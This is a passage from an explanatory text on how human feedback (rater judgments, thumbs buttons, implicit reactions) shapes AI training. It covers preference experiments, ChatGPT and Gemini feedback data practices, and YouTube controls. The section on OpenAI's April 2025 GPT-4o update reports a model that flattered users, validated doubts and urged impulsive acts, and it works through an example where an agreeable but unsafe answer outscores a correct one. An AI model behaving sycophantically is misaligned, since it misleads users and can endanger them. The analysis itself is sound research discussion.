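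The learner treats these numbers as rewards. This can be harmless, since a van that always takes the move with the highest number will drive well. But equal-length clips still can't rule out a constant error. If the learner's numbers are all too high by more than 1 point, the van earns a positive total reward by driving back and forth, much as the dog collected praise by walking in a loop.

### Three ways to influence raters

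In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's choices better match whichever assumption the learner used. Participants first learned to play the delivery game and what everything in it was worth, including a loss of 50 points for hitting a sheep. They then compared pairs of clips, mostly three moves long. The learner had to infer the point values from these comparisons.

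In the first experiment, 39 people saw the partial return beside each clip, labelled "score". Another 43 saw the regret, labelled "opportunity cost", along with the two scores used to calculate it. A control group of 42 saw only the clips. Nobody told participants to use the numbers, and everyone was asked "Which shows better behavior?" This was a proof of concept, because a real team that could calculate these numbers would already know the rewards and wouldn't need raters.

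The second experiment trained people in groups of ten. One group learned to calculate the "score so far" (partial return), and another learned to calculate the "biggest possible final score", which ranks two clips from the same start exactly as regret does. They practised on 18 pairs, with feedback on the last 12, and learned what to ignore. The partial return group, for instance, learned not to choose a path because the van looked likely to score more later. Each person then judged 50 new pairs without help.

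The third experiment changed only the question that raters answered, with nine people in each group. The researchers asked the control group "Which path do you prefer?" They asked another group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage judgments by partial return, and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage judgments by regret. They had picked these wordings by a vote among themselves.

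They also ran two follow-ups, each with ten people per group. One trained people in the delivery game and then had them judge clips from a space game with different rewards. The other changed the question in a version of the delivery game where tunnels sent the van to a random place.

The table shows the share of choices that matched the intended rule, with and without the intervention. The last column compares the rewards that the learner inferred. To compare them, the team trained on samples of various sizes and counted how often the result was near-optimal, meaning that its performance was at least 90% of the way from random driving to the best possible driving.

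| Intervention | Intended rule | Control group | With intervention | Learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Showing the quantity | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
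| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| New question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| New question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |
| New question, game with tunnels | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

Showing raters the quantity and training them in the same game each had a statistically significant effect for both rules (p < 0.01). The new question had a significant effect only for partial return (p < 0.05). The team also measured how probable each formula made the raters' actual choices, which allows for some randomness in their answers. Those results largely agree with the table.

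The control groups' choices, made without any influence, matched regret more often than partial return in every experiment that compared the two. This supports Knox's original claim, but it also left less room for the interventions to move people towards regret.

### How far to trust these results

The large effect of showing the quantity may be partly due to the choice of clips. In the second of two rounds of comparisons, one clip of each pair ended early. By the reported counts, these pairs made up 21% of the control group's data but 46% of the partial return group's and 41% of the regret group's. Many were probably easy to judge, since a van that has just reached its destination looks good under either rule. The training and question experiments avoid this problem because every group judged the same pairs.

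Those experiments were small, however, with only nine or ten people in each group. Their statistical tests count several hundred choices as independent, but one person's choices tend to resemble each other, so the p-values are probably too low.

Many participants also failed the comprehension and attention checks. In the training experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues discarded data from 9 of 19 people in the control group, 9 of 19 who learned partial return and only 1 of 11 who learned regret. In the question experiment, they discarded data from 33 of 60 people and gave up looking for a tenth person in the regret group. The results therefore come from people who understood the game well. A labelling project that can't test its raters against known rewards would have trouble finding such people.

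The comparison of learned rewards is the least certain part. The team judged it by looking at graphs, without a statistical test. Oddly, people who learned regret and then switched to the space game also produced better rewards than the control group, although their choices matched regret no more often. Perhaps the match rate doesn't capture something useful in their choices, but the better rewards could also be due to luck.

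### Why training sometimes failed

People who had learned partial return followed the rule fairly well, but a learner that assumed partial return did worse with their choices than with the control group's. The paper concludes that all the training improved the learned rewards, but its own results contradict this.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues blame the constant error that equal-length clips can't reveal. In this experiment the clips came from random moves, and few showed the van reaching its destination early. To test this explanation, they added 50 artificial comparisons, each between a clip in which the van reached its destination early and one in which it didn't, labelled according to the true rewards. The learner then reached near-optimal behaviour more often with every group's data. The same comparisons made little difference to a learner that assumed regret, which fits the explanation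 and suggests that the improvement didn't come simply from adding correct labels.

The learner that assumed partial return did well with choices from people trained to use regret. It may have learned advantages and used them as rewards, which works well enough in this game. A team that trained its raters to match the learner's assumption could therefore have ended up with a worse system than a team that trained them to use regret.

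Regret training failed in the space game for a different reason. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people were tired after learning a difficult calculation and then a second game. On a seven-point scale of how hard it was to stay focused, the regret group averaged 2.4 and the partial return group 1.2. The regret group rated their ability to work out regret at 4.6, while the partial return group rated their ability to work out partial return at 6.0. Both differences were significant, but 2.4 is near the "very easy" end of the scale, so fatigue may be only part of the reason. The control group in the space game already matched regret 73% of the time, so a laborious calculation may have added little to people's intuition.

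Rewording a question can also have unintended effects. In the game with tunnels, the team asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that people would consider where the van ended up, including by luck. The wording had no significant effect in that direction. Instead, it moved people significantly towards judging the quality of the decisions, which the question about decision-making had not done.

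### People who know they are training an AI

Hatgis-Kessell's team told people how to judge, but people may also change their choices when told only that an AI will learn from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool studied this in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (2023) using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and, if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything.

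Participants played 24 rounds as the second player. In each round, a human or AI partner offered them between $1 and $6 out of $10. In the first experiment, 110 people learned that their answers would train an AI that they would face in a later session. In every round, they saw a reminder with a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI". A control group of 103 people saw no such message. Both groups could only accept or reject each offer.

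The people who thought they were training an AI rejected more offers of $1 to $3 (p = 0.01), while the groups treated offers of $4 to $6 alike. They may have rejected low offers because a fairer AI would pay them more in the later session. A second experiment therefore added 107 people who learned that only others would face the AI. They rejected low offers about as often as the 127 people who expected to face it themselves, and both groups did so more than the 101 people in the control group (p < 0.001). The gap was roughly 0.4 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.6 to 0.7 in the second, calculated from the reported tests.

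One random round counted towards a bonus of 5% of the player's winnings, so rejecting an offer of $3 cost only 15 cents at most. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently with more at stake. The webcam picture is another possible problem because it may have made people feel watched, and the control group never saw it.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments in which people changed their choices to make an AI fairer. Those who had trained the AI also kept up the changed behaviour when they later repeated the task, even though they were told that their answers would no longer train anything. The researchers interpret this as habit. If they are right, a company can't restore people's ordinary choices simply by announcing that training has ended.

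Three later experiments set self-interest against fairness more directly. Some participants trained an AI to respond to proposals that they or other people would make in a later session. A calculating player would accept an offer of $1, because it pays a little now and teaches the AI to accept low offers, which the player could exploit later. Treiman, Ho and Kool found in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025) that participants rejected unfair offers anyway. They conclude that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on working out what would benefit them.

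### The same button with a different meaning

These experiments kept the controls the same but changed what people thought using them would do. Suppose a player finds an offer of $2 insulting but normally accepts it, because the money is worth 50 cents more to them than the satisfaction of refusing. If the player hears that an AI will learn from the answer, and thinks that teaching it to be fair is worth a dollar, rejecting becomes the better choice by 50 cents.

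The data file then contains a rejection instead of an acceptance. A learner that treats every answer as an ordinary choice will wrongly infer that this person would rather have nothing than $2. The person was sending a message about how the AI should behave. This is reinterpreted input, like the praise Ho's participants gave virtual dogs.

If developers are building an AI that makes fair proposals, the rejections may be better training data than ordinary choices, because people are stating the standard they want the AI to meet. But if the developers want to predict how customers respond to offers, the same data will overstate how often customers refuse. Ho describes this problem in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024) as a mismatch between training and deployment.

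The participants also had to guess how the AI would learn, since Treiman's team had not told them. An AI trained to keep as much money as possible would respond to rejections by offering more. One trained to imitate the participants would learn to reject offers itself. People with different guesses could reasonably give different answers to the same offer, and the file would not show which guess each person had made.

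### What disclosure can do

Telling people exactly how a system uses their answers should reduce guessing, but only if they take in the information. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) let some participants choose whether to contribute to AI training and whether to read how the training would use their data. Most agreed to contribute, and most did not read the explanation. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, a detailed explanation held people's attention for about as long as a brief one and changed their behaviour about as much.

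Treiman and colleagues conclude that disclosure changes the data only when people engage with it. But the readers in the first experiment chose to read it, so they may have already cared more about fairness. Either way, a dataset collected after such a notice mixes people who are teaching the AI with people who are just playing the game. A team could compare the two groups by recording who opened the explanation.

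A useful disclosure to paid raters would be more specific than a notice that an AI will learn from them. It would have helped to tell WebGPT's contractors that only the final rating counted. Anthropic came close when it explained to workers why they should click towards the middle for bad replies, but it didn't tell them which buttons counted.

Since many people skip explanations, the best place for this information may be the question itself. In Hatgis-Kessell's experiment, asking which path had better immediate outcomes raised agreement with partial return by about ten percentage points. That is less than half the effect of training people in the same game, but it takes almost no extra effort. Because other wordings failed, a team would need to test its question on raters before relying on it.

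### Changing the learner or changing the raters

Fitting the learner to people lets raters judge as they normally do. The evidence from the delivery game favours this approach, since untrained people already lean towards regret. But it makes the computation harder, because calculating regret requires finding the best possible behaviour under the learner's current estimate of the rewards, which changes whenever the estimate does. Hatgis-Kessell's team used an approximation even in a small grid game. They mention a newer method, contrastive preference learning, that assumes regret but avoids calculating it by learning the behaviour directly.

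No formula will describe everyone, either. In the control groups of the training and question experiments, regret matched between 66% and 73% of choices. Some of the mismatches were surely mistakes, but people also differ in what they look for, as the robot teachers who scored the card game Set did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that influencing raters can reduce these mismatches whichever formula a team chooses. Influencing raters also lets a team keep partial return, which is simpler to compute and has far more research behind it.

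The main objection to training raters is that they may report the model's assumption instead of their own view. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods change only how people express their values, not the values themselves. Their experiments can't really test this, because participants were given the values, such as 1 point for a coin, along with the rules of the game. A rater who compares real robots or chatbots isn't given any values, and teaching that person what "better" means could easily change what they want as well as how they express it.

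Participants' own reports partly support this worry. After the delivery game, the researchers asked how often people had agreed with the rule they were taught, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The regret group averaged 6.3 and the partial return group 4.2. In the space game, the partial return group rated its agreement at 4.8 but followed the rule in 86% of choices. By then the question on the screen was which path had the highest score so far, so participants were doing arithmetic, and many of their answers probably differed from their own preferences.

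Such answers are still useful if the learner treats them as comparisons of points earned. When a rater correctly reports that clip A has earned more points, the learner can still work out that A is the worse route, provided it also learns what the destination is worth. But someone who later reads the labels as a record of what people prefer could be misled. A team that trains its raters should therefore store the instructions and the question with the labels. It could also ask a sample of untrained people to judge the same clips, which would show where the training had changed the answer.

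Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of judgment on purpose. In their lottery example, the learner finds out from judgments of outcomes that winning is better than losing, and from judgments of decisions that buying the ticket was unwise. Collecting both would take more work than collecting one, but raters would no longer have to express two different opinions with one click.

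### Single answers and longer tasks

Most preference data for chat models comes from comparisons of single answers, and there the choice between partial return and regret makes no difference. Both answers to the rice question start from the same prompt, so the best possible score at the start, V*, is the same for both. If training treats each answer as the end of the task, nothing follows it and V*(end) is 0. The regret of an answer is then V* − r, where r is its reward, and:

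regret of B − regret of A = (V* − r(B)) − (V* − r(A)) = r(A) − r(B)

This is the same difference that partial return uses, so both formulas predict the same choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues make this point and limit their claims mainly to tasks with several steps. They expect their methods to be more useful for language models that work through longer tasks, but add that, to their knowledge, developers have not widely built multi-turn interactions into this kind of training.

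The distinction would matter again if raters compared parts of a conversation. Suppose they see only the first reply from each of two chatbots. One gives a general storage time for cooked rice, and the other asks whether the rice went into the fridge straight away. A rater judging immediate results would choose the first chatbot, while one judging decisions might choose the second because its question could lead to safer advice.

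Raters' beliefs about training could affect even a single choice. A rater who personally likes the friendlier rice answer might reject it after learning that the choice will shape what a chatbot tells thousands of other people. Treiman's experiments make this plausible, but they involved only offers of money.

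## Thumbs-up and thumbs-down in ChatGPT and other assistants

Treiman's participants saw a reminder in every round that an AI would learn from their answers. People who use ChatGPT see small thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons, with no instructions on when to use each. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported 500 million weekly users in spring 2025. If one in a hundred of them rated one response a week, OpenAI would collect 5 million ratings a week, more than three times the number Meta collected from paid raters for Llama 2.

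### From a text box to a side-by-side choice

OpenAI at first asked ChatGPT's users for much more than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In December 2022, it ran a contest in which people described risks and harms in their own words, and the winners received $500 in credits. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) documents how the built-in feedback controls looked in May 2023 and again a year later.

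In May 2023, pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down opened a text box with checkboxes based on a common standard for AI behaviour, "helpful, honest, and harmless". Users who regenerated an answer were asked whether the new one was better, worse or the same. By May 2024, a thumbs-down opened a list of preset reasons instead of the text box, and ChatGPT sometimes showed users two answers and had them pick the one they preferred. Cooper and Zafiroglu see this as a steady narrowing from free text towards single buttons. The change also made the data more suitable for training a reward model, because a choice between two answers has the same form as a paid rater's comparison.

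Complaints on OpenAI's community forum show that a click can mean something other than a judgment of the answer, though they don't show how often. In the thread *Suggestion for Improving Thumbs-Up/Thumbs-Down Feedback System*, one user notes that ChatGPT often ends an answer with an offer, such as to search further. A user who presses thumbs-down to decline the offer may have no complaint about the answer. Others had pressed the wrong thumb and found no way to undo it, or objected that OpenAI had since combined the two thumbs in one menu. Someone who appears to work for OpenAI promised to pass the requests on.

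The question after regenerating has a similar flaw. *Extend* reports that its author often regenerated answers because the server had failed, and then had to say whether the new answer was better or worse than an error message. None of the options fitted. "Better" would be true in a sense, but a learner that compared the two texts would gain nothing from it.

The side-by-side choice gives users the most trouble because it interrupts them. In *Stupid Feature*, one user complains of having to choose between two nearly identical answers, or between two wrong ones. In *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, a user reports deleting the chat whenever the choice appears. Someone who only wants to get back to work can click either answer, and that click looks the same as a real preference.

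In *Incorrect use of UI/UX when choosing "Which response do you prefer?"*, a programmer reports that the whole answer was clickable, so trying to select text or press "Copy Code" chose that answer as the preferred one before the programmer could test the code. Another user could not reproduce the problem at first but later ran into it too. This is unannounced use of a click as a vote, and it would also have skewed the data, since people may copy the answer on the left first.

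### What people think a thumb rates

A thumb icon has no wording, so users have to guess what it refers to. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, studied how people make that guess. The team, from a research institute in Berkeley and the shopping site eBay, inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found feedback tools in 32 of them. Twenty-four eBay employees, including designers, lawyers and engineers, then assessed a selection of these tools against 11 usability criteria. Finally, 13 eBay customers tried a prototype feedback form while thinking aloud.

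Even when a feature produced only one item, some of the customers thought the thumbs rated that item, while others thought they rated the whole feature. When an assistant returned both a text and a list of products, customers and employees differed on whether the thumbs covered only the products, the products and the text, or the entire feature.

Suppose a shopping assistant correctly explains how to choose a winter tyre but then lists summer tyres, and a customer presses thumbs-down because of the list. If the training code attaches the vote to the explanation instead of the list, the reward model learns to score a good explanation lower.

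People also had different ideas of what thumbs were for. Each customer worked through an invented problem, and those whose problem was an unhelpful answer went straight to the thumbs. Some of those with a more serious problem, such as a potentially harmful answer, looked for a way to report it instead, because they thought the thumbs were only for voting. In ChatGPT, reporting an answer from inside a conversation starts with a thumbs-down, followed by "Safety or Legal concern" in a list of issues, though OpenAI also offers a web form for reports. A user who thinks a thumb is too trivial for a dangerous answer may never open that list, so thumbs data could underrepresent complaints about dangerous answers compared with dull ones.

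Employees did not know what some of the preset reasons meant, such as "Being lazy" or "overactive refusal", and found it hard to tell "irrelevant" from "inaccurate". In the prototype, most customers were unsure whether they could pick several reasons or wrongly assumed that they could not. If developers count how often users pick each reason, some of the differences will come from the wording and layout of the list.

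Frik and colleagues recommend keeping the thumbs, which customers preferred to stars or a text link, and adding a bold label that names what the user is rating, such as "Share feedback on image". The label would take little work to add and would resolve much of the disagreement over what a rating covers. The solution is less clear for answers with several parts, because employees feared that giving each part its own pair of thumbs would confuse people further.

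The study is better at finding problems than at measuring how common they are. The customers were between 36 and 70 years old, all used eBay, and reacted to problems the researchers had invented. Two of the four authors worked at eBay, and the study assessed eBay features among others.

### A survey of 526 ChatGPT users

Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 about feedback they had already given. They recruited participants through social media, technical forums and the recruitment site Prolific. Of these users, 76.0% had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down, 62.9% had rated a regenerated answer and 29.0% had written a comment. Among those who used the thumbs, 53.3% said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT.

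Cooper and Zafiroglu stress that these percentages do not describe ChatGPT users in general. They screened people on Prolific with questions about chatbot use and feedback, so the sample probably overrepresents people who give feedback. More than three quarters of respondents were under 35, 63.1% were men, and 41.0% had seriously used AI or data science tools before ChatGPT. The researchers also had no access to OpenAI's records, so they relied on respondents' memories.

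Among the 152 survey respondents who had written comments, the main reasons for doing so were to contribute to AI development, comment on their own use of ChatGPT, report a fault or suggest a feature. Social or ethical concerns came last, although OpenAI had asked for reports of harm when it launched ChatGPT.

When commenters were asked whether OpenAI had addressed their reason for commenting, 47.4% were neutral, 23.7% tended to agree and 16.4% tended to disagree. Only 11.2% had received any follow-up. Being neutral was reasonable, because commenters had little way to find out. Sophie's players could watch the robot ignore the bowl they had clicked on, and they gave up on that control. But a ChatGPT user who reports an invented quotation sees the same model the next day, and if a later version stops inventing quotations, the user can't tell whether the report contributed.

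Cooper and Zafiroglu analysed the controls using a framework by Davis for grading how strongly a design pushes people towards or away from an action. Gibson and Gaver had mainly asked whether an action was possible and visible. Davis's framework also covers how the push varies between people, depending on what they notice, what they can do, and whether their social position gives their input any standing.

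| Term in the framework | What it covers in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Request | Feedback in terms of "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
| Demand | Using ChatGPT before giving any feedback |
| Encourage | Thumbs, ratings of regenerated answers, comments on performance |
| Discourage | Feedback from groups, discussion among users |
| Refuse | Changing feedback later |
| Allow | Discussing ChatGPT elsewhere, such as on social media |

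Better buttons could not remove one consequence of the second row. Someone who has never used ChatGPT can still receive a letter it wrote or lose work to it, but has no thumbs-up or thumbs-down button to press. Users who do have the buttons may also miss them. Among respondents who had given no feedback through the interface, the most common reason was that they didn't know they could (34.6% of 78 people).

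Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that the design of the controls steers people towards commenting on performance. The survey can't show this, because everyone used the same interface. Users could raise ethical concerns in the open text box, but they may have cared more about getting correct answers. Researchers could test the claim by giving some users a form that asks about harm and comparing their comments with those of users who get the existing form. Frik and colleagues found that many products left bias and offensive content out of their preset reasons or placed them a level deeper in the menu, which makes the steering plausible.

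### What a thumb sends along

A rating is useless for training without the answer it refers to, and an answer is hard to judge without the question, so companies store the conversation with the rating. Users who have told a company not to train on their chats may not expect that rating an answer can make the conversation available for training.

For personal accounts, OpenAI trains on conversations unless the user turns off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that if people who have opted out give feedback, "the entire conversation associated with that feedback may be used to train our ...", and its *Data controls in ChatGPT* repeats the rule. Rating the twentieth answer in a conversation therefore makes the previous nineteen available for training too.

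Google (2026) states that if a Gemini user has switched off "Keep Activity", the setting that saves chats and allows training on them, feedback also sends the last 24 hours of the user's chats, including any uploaded files and data from connected apps. If someone with the setting off asks Gemini about a medical test in the morning and gives a recipe a thumbs-up in the evening, Google may receive the morning's chat as context for the recipe. In ChatGPT, the same thumbs-up would cover only the conversation containing the recipe.

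| | What the company stores with a thumb | If the user has turned training off |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The entire conversation | OpenAI may still train on that conversation |
| Gemini | The associated conversation and content included in it | Google also collects the last 24 hours of chats and may use them to develop its models |
| Claude | The entire conversation, for up to 5 years | Anthropic may train on feedback and does not spell out this case |

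Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* adds that trained staff review feedback and that Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. If Keep Activity is off and the user gives no feedback, Google deletes chats after 72 hours. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that the company removes the link to the user's identity before using feedback and doesn't combine the feedback with the user's other conversations. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default.

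Companies explain this in help pages, but people decide whether to give feedback when they see the button. In most of the products that Frik and colleagues examined, nothing at the button indicated how the company would use the feedback or what data would be sent with it. When there was a notice, it usually appeared in the form that opened after the user pressed a thumb, and some products had already sent the vote by then.

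Many of the 13 customers expected a thumbs-down to include the answer and the exchange that led to it. Only two mentioned that other data, such as location or purchase history, might be sent too. Most didn't mind, and some wanted the company to have more context to fix the problem. One was unhappy that the session record would be included because it was unclear how far back it went. These reactions were mild, but the customers were imagining problems with eBay listings, and many users now ask chatbots for personal advice.

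A clearer notice would help only people who read it, and most of Treiman's participants skipped an explanation of AI training when they had the choice. A company could instead let opted-out users submit a thumbs-up or thumbs-down that is used only in overall statistics, and ask them separately whether they want to share the conversation. The company would lose some training data, but every conversation it kept would come from someone who had agreed to share it.

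### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Thumbs can also mislead a learner when every user knows what they are rating. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

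OpenAI published two accounts of what had gone wrong. In the first, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and described thumbs ratings as one of the signals it ordinarily uses to teach its models. In the second, from May 2, it said the update had introduced an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

The two accounts can both be true if OpenAI had previously used thumbs in some other way. Cooper and Zafiroglu give an example from 2023, when OpenAI used feedback on false answers, together with other labelled comparisons, to train reward models that made GPT-4 less likely than GPT-3.5 to invent facts. That use selected one kind of complaint, so it was narrower than a general thumbs signal, which rewards whatever users like.

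OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, and their weights matter as much as the signals themselves. OpenAI has not published its formula, but a simple version with two signals would be:

reward = (1 − w) × primary score + w × thumbs score

Here w is the weight of the thumbs signal. Suppose a user writes that they always keep cooked rice for a week and asks ChatGPT to confirm that this is fine. Answer A politely disagrees, while answer B agrees and praises the user for not wasting food. Each answer goes to 1,000 people. A gets 5 thumbs up and 5 down, and B gets 18 up and 2 down, so their thumbs scores are 0.5 and 0.9. The primary reward model scores the correct answer higher, giving A 0.8 and B 0.6.

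| Weight of thumbs (w) | Reward for A, which disagrees | Reward for B, which agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

At any weight above one third, training favours the answer that could make people ill. The primary reward model is as accurate as before, but its score no longer determines the outcome. OpenAI similarly believes that the changes in the update together reduced the influence of its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

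Such a signal can also depend on very few people. In the example, only 10 people out of 1,000 rated answer A and 20 rated answer B. The rest may have disliked both answers or never thought about rating them. The 18 people who approved of B sincerely meant that they liked it, but nobody had asked them whether it was correct.

OpenAI attributed the sycophancy only partly to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory (information kept from a user's earlier chats) and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed when combined with the others. It thought that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, because feedback can favour agreeable answers. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

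The thumbs signal plausibly contributed, but it's unclear how much. Neither account mentions retraining the same update without the signal, which would measure its effect directly. OpenAI also defended the signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because people may press it when an answer is correct or when it compliments them.

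User feedback also influenced the decision to release the April update, and this second role may have mattered as much as the first. Before a release, OpenAI gives the new model to a small number of users and compares their thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage with those for the old model. The April update did well in this test. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but its launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the company released the model because users seemed to like it.

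A model trained partly to earn thumbs-up will tend to do well in a test that counts them, even if its answers are no better. If the training signal favours flattery, a test based on similar votes has the same bias and is unlikely to reveal it. The testers' impressions did not depend on these votes, and OpenAI later concluded that it should have given them more weight.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and block releases over behaviour problems even when user tests look good. It also planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which should help with answers people like at first and regret later. This would help less with the rice question, because a user who never falls ill could stay satisfied with the wrong answer for years.

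### Ordinary replies as ratings

Developers have a strong reason to look for feedback other than thumbs, because people rarely use them. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined nine weeks of records from a coding assistant used by Google's programmers. The 372 programmers in their sample exchanged about 36,000 turns with it and pressed a thumb on about 200 of them, or 0.6%. That is roughly one thumb for every two people in nine weeks, far less than Cooper and Zafiroglu's respondents reported. The two groups used different tools, but people may also overestimate how often they rate.

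Programmers sometimes reacted to an answer in their next message. One wrote that a fix had worked great, and another demanded, "this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!" Nam and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to classify each message as positive, neutral or negative, and treated that label as a rating of the preceding answer. The model classified about 7% of turns as negative and 1% as positive, so this method produced a positive or negative rating more than 13 times as often as the thumbs buttons did.

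Programmers often paste error messages into the chat, and the classifier at first mislabelled these as anger. Nam and colleagues added a step that separated what the person had written from the pasted text. Two of them then labelled a sample of messages by hand, and the classifier agreed with their final labels in 75% of cases. It matched 85% of the negative labels but only 69% of the positive ones. Thumbs and messages tended to agree in the 32 turns that had both a thumb and a clearly positive or negative message, but that is a small sample on which to base a replacement for thumbs.

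Among the messages with a clear tone, negative ones outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. Nam and colleagues suggest that programmers have to write again when an answer fails but can carry on working when they are satisfied. A learner that used only these messages would therefore get many examples of failure and few of success. Nam and colleagues also acknowledge that a programmer can be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased with a subtly wrong one. They propose the method mainly for finding conversations worth studying. They also suggest using it to select training data but did not test that.

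Users often don't type what they think of a reply. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had 1,058 people carry out everyday tasks with one of 20 chatbots and privately note why they sent each message and what they thought of each reply. In one conversation, a nervous first-time traveller asked for help preparing for a trip to a conference. The traveller privately noted that the reply was generic and overlooked the conference, but the next message only asked for a structured breakdown. Anyone reading the chat would think the traveller was satisfied and wanted more detail.

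Such cases could be common, because open corrections were rare. Only 2.9% of messages repeated or revised an earlier request, while 57.0% extended or built on what came before. Jin and colleagues found that leading language models struggled to infer the private notes from the conversation. Giving a model the notes improved its predictions of users' behaviour by 41.7% in relative terms, so the notes contained information that the messages did not. Writing the notes may have made people more critical, however. Each task also lasted at most ten minutes.

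### Learning from thanks and silence

A misread reaction can do more harm when a model trains on it repeatedly. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested this with small language models that attempted 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. The 127 runs covered up to a simulated year each. In most of them, the model shopped on a simulated website and a simulated user commented on each purchase. Some runs judged attempts by the true outcome, some had the model judge its own work, and others used a separate model that read only the user's request and reaction.

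Kongsilp trained the first version of this reader on about 45,000 reactions, most of them from real chats. It gave a verdict on two thirds of new reactions from the same source, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. However, it classified "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise, with a confidence above 0.9. Polite reactions to failures were rare in its training data, so errors on them hardly affected its average accuracy.

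A second version was trained on more varied examples, including invented ones of people being politely unhappy. It also wrongly counted it as a success when people politely gave up. In three of five runs, the shopping model collapsed after training on such mistakes on the first night.

The damage depends on both how often the model fails and how often the reader errs. Suppose 27 of a day's 30 attempts fail, and the reader wrongly accepts 8% of the failures, or about two. If it also accepts two of the three successes, half of that night's lessons teach the model to repeat a mistake. The same error rate would do little harm to a model that usually succeeds. Across 97 two-week runs, the share of failures among the lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with how a run ended.

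The third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, so silence, "hmm" and "I guess that'll do" produced no label. This is more cautious than SPARC, which counted a teacher's silence as approval. For two weeks, four of five runs stayed close to those that learned from the true outcome. Performance then slowly declined, and by day 60 it was no better than when the model judged itself. The lessons were still mostly correct, but ignoring ambiguous reactions left few of them.

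In another set of runs, the model worked as a customer service agent. The simulated customers could see the conversation but not the database in which the agent made changes. The reader interpreted their reactions correctly, but in 80% of the attempts it accepted, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway.

Better reading could not have solved this, because if customers can't see the outcome, they thank the agent equally often whether it succeeds or fails. The share of failures among the thanked attempts then equals the agent's failure rate, so if an agent fails four times in five, 80% of the thanked attempts it learns from will be failures. Thumbs would have the same problem, since a customer who believes a refund is on its way has no reason to press thumbs-down.

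Kongsilp used very small models and simulated users, so the speed of the collapse may not carry over to a system like ChatGPT, whose developers combine many signals and test each version before release. Hidden outcomes are a problem for models of any size. Asking later would sometimes help, because the customer will know within a week or two whether the refund arrived. But someone who falls ill after following a chatbot's advice about rice may never connect the two.

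## Feedback buttons on YouTube and Facebook

People who press a feedback button on YouTube can look for its effect in the new recommendations they get whenever they open the site. But they can't see what YouTube would have recommended if they hadn't pressed it. In 2022 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published an experiment that compared recommendations with and without button presses.

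### Mozilla's experiment

In *Does This Button Work?*, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested four YouTube controls. "Dislike" is the thumbs-down on a video's page. "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" are in a menu beside each recommendation. The fourth control removes a video from the user's watch history.

Volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly assigned each of them to one of six groups. For five of the groups, the extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video and recommendation. In four of these, the button sent YouTube one of the four signals, always the same one for a given person. In the fifth, the control group, it sent nothing. The sixth group saw no button.

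Mozilla's *Quantitative study* covered 22,722 volunteers and 567,880,195 recommendations between December 2021 and June 2022. The evidence about the buttons comes from only the 6,147 volunteers who rejected at least one video. They rejected 30,314 videos in total.

The control group's button was a deliberate false affordance, like the clickable objects in Sophie's Kitchen, because Mozilla needed people to reject videos without sending that feedback to YouTube. If it had compared people who use YouTube's buttons with people who don't, any difference could have come from what the two groups watch.

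### Counting prevented recommendations

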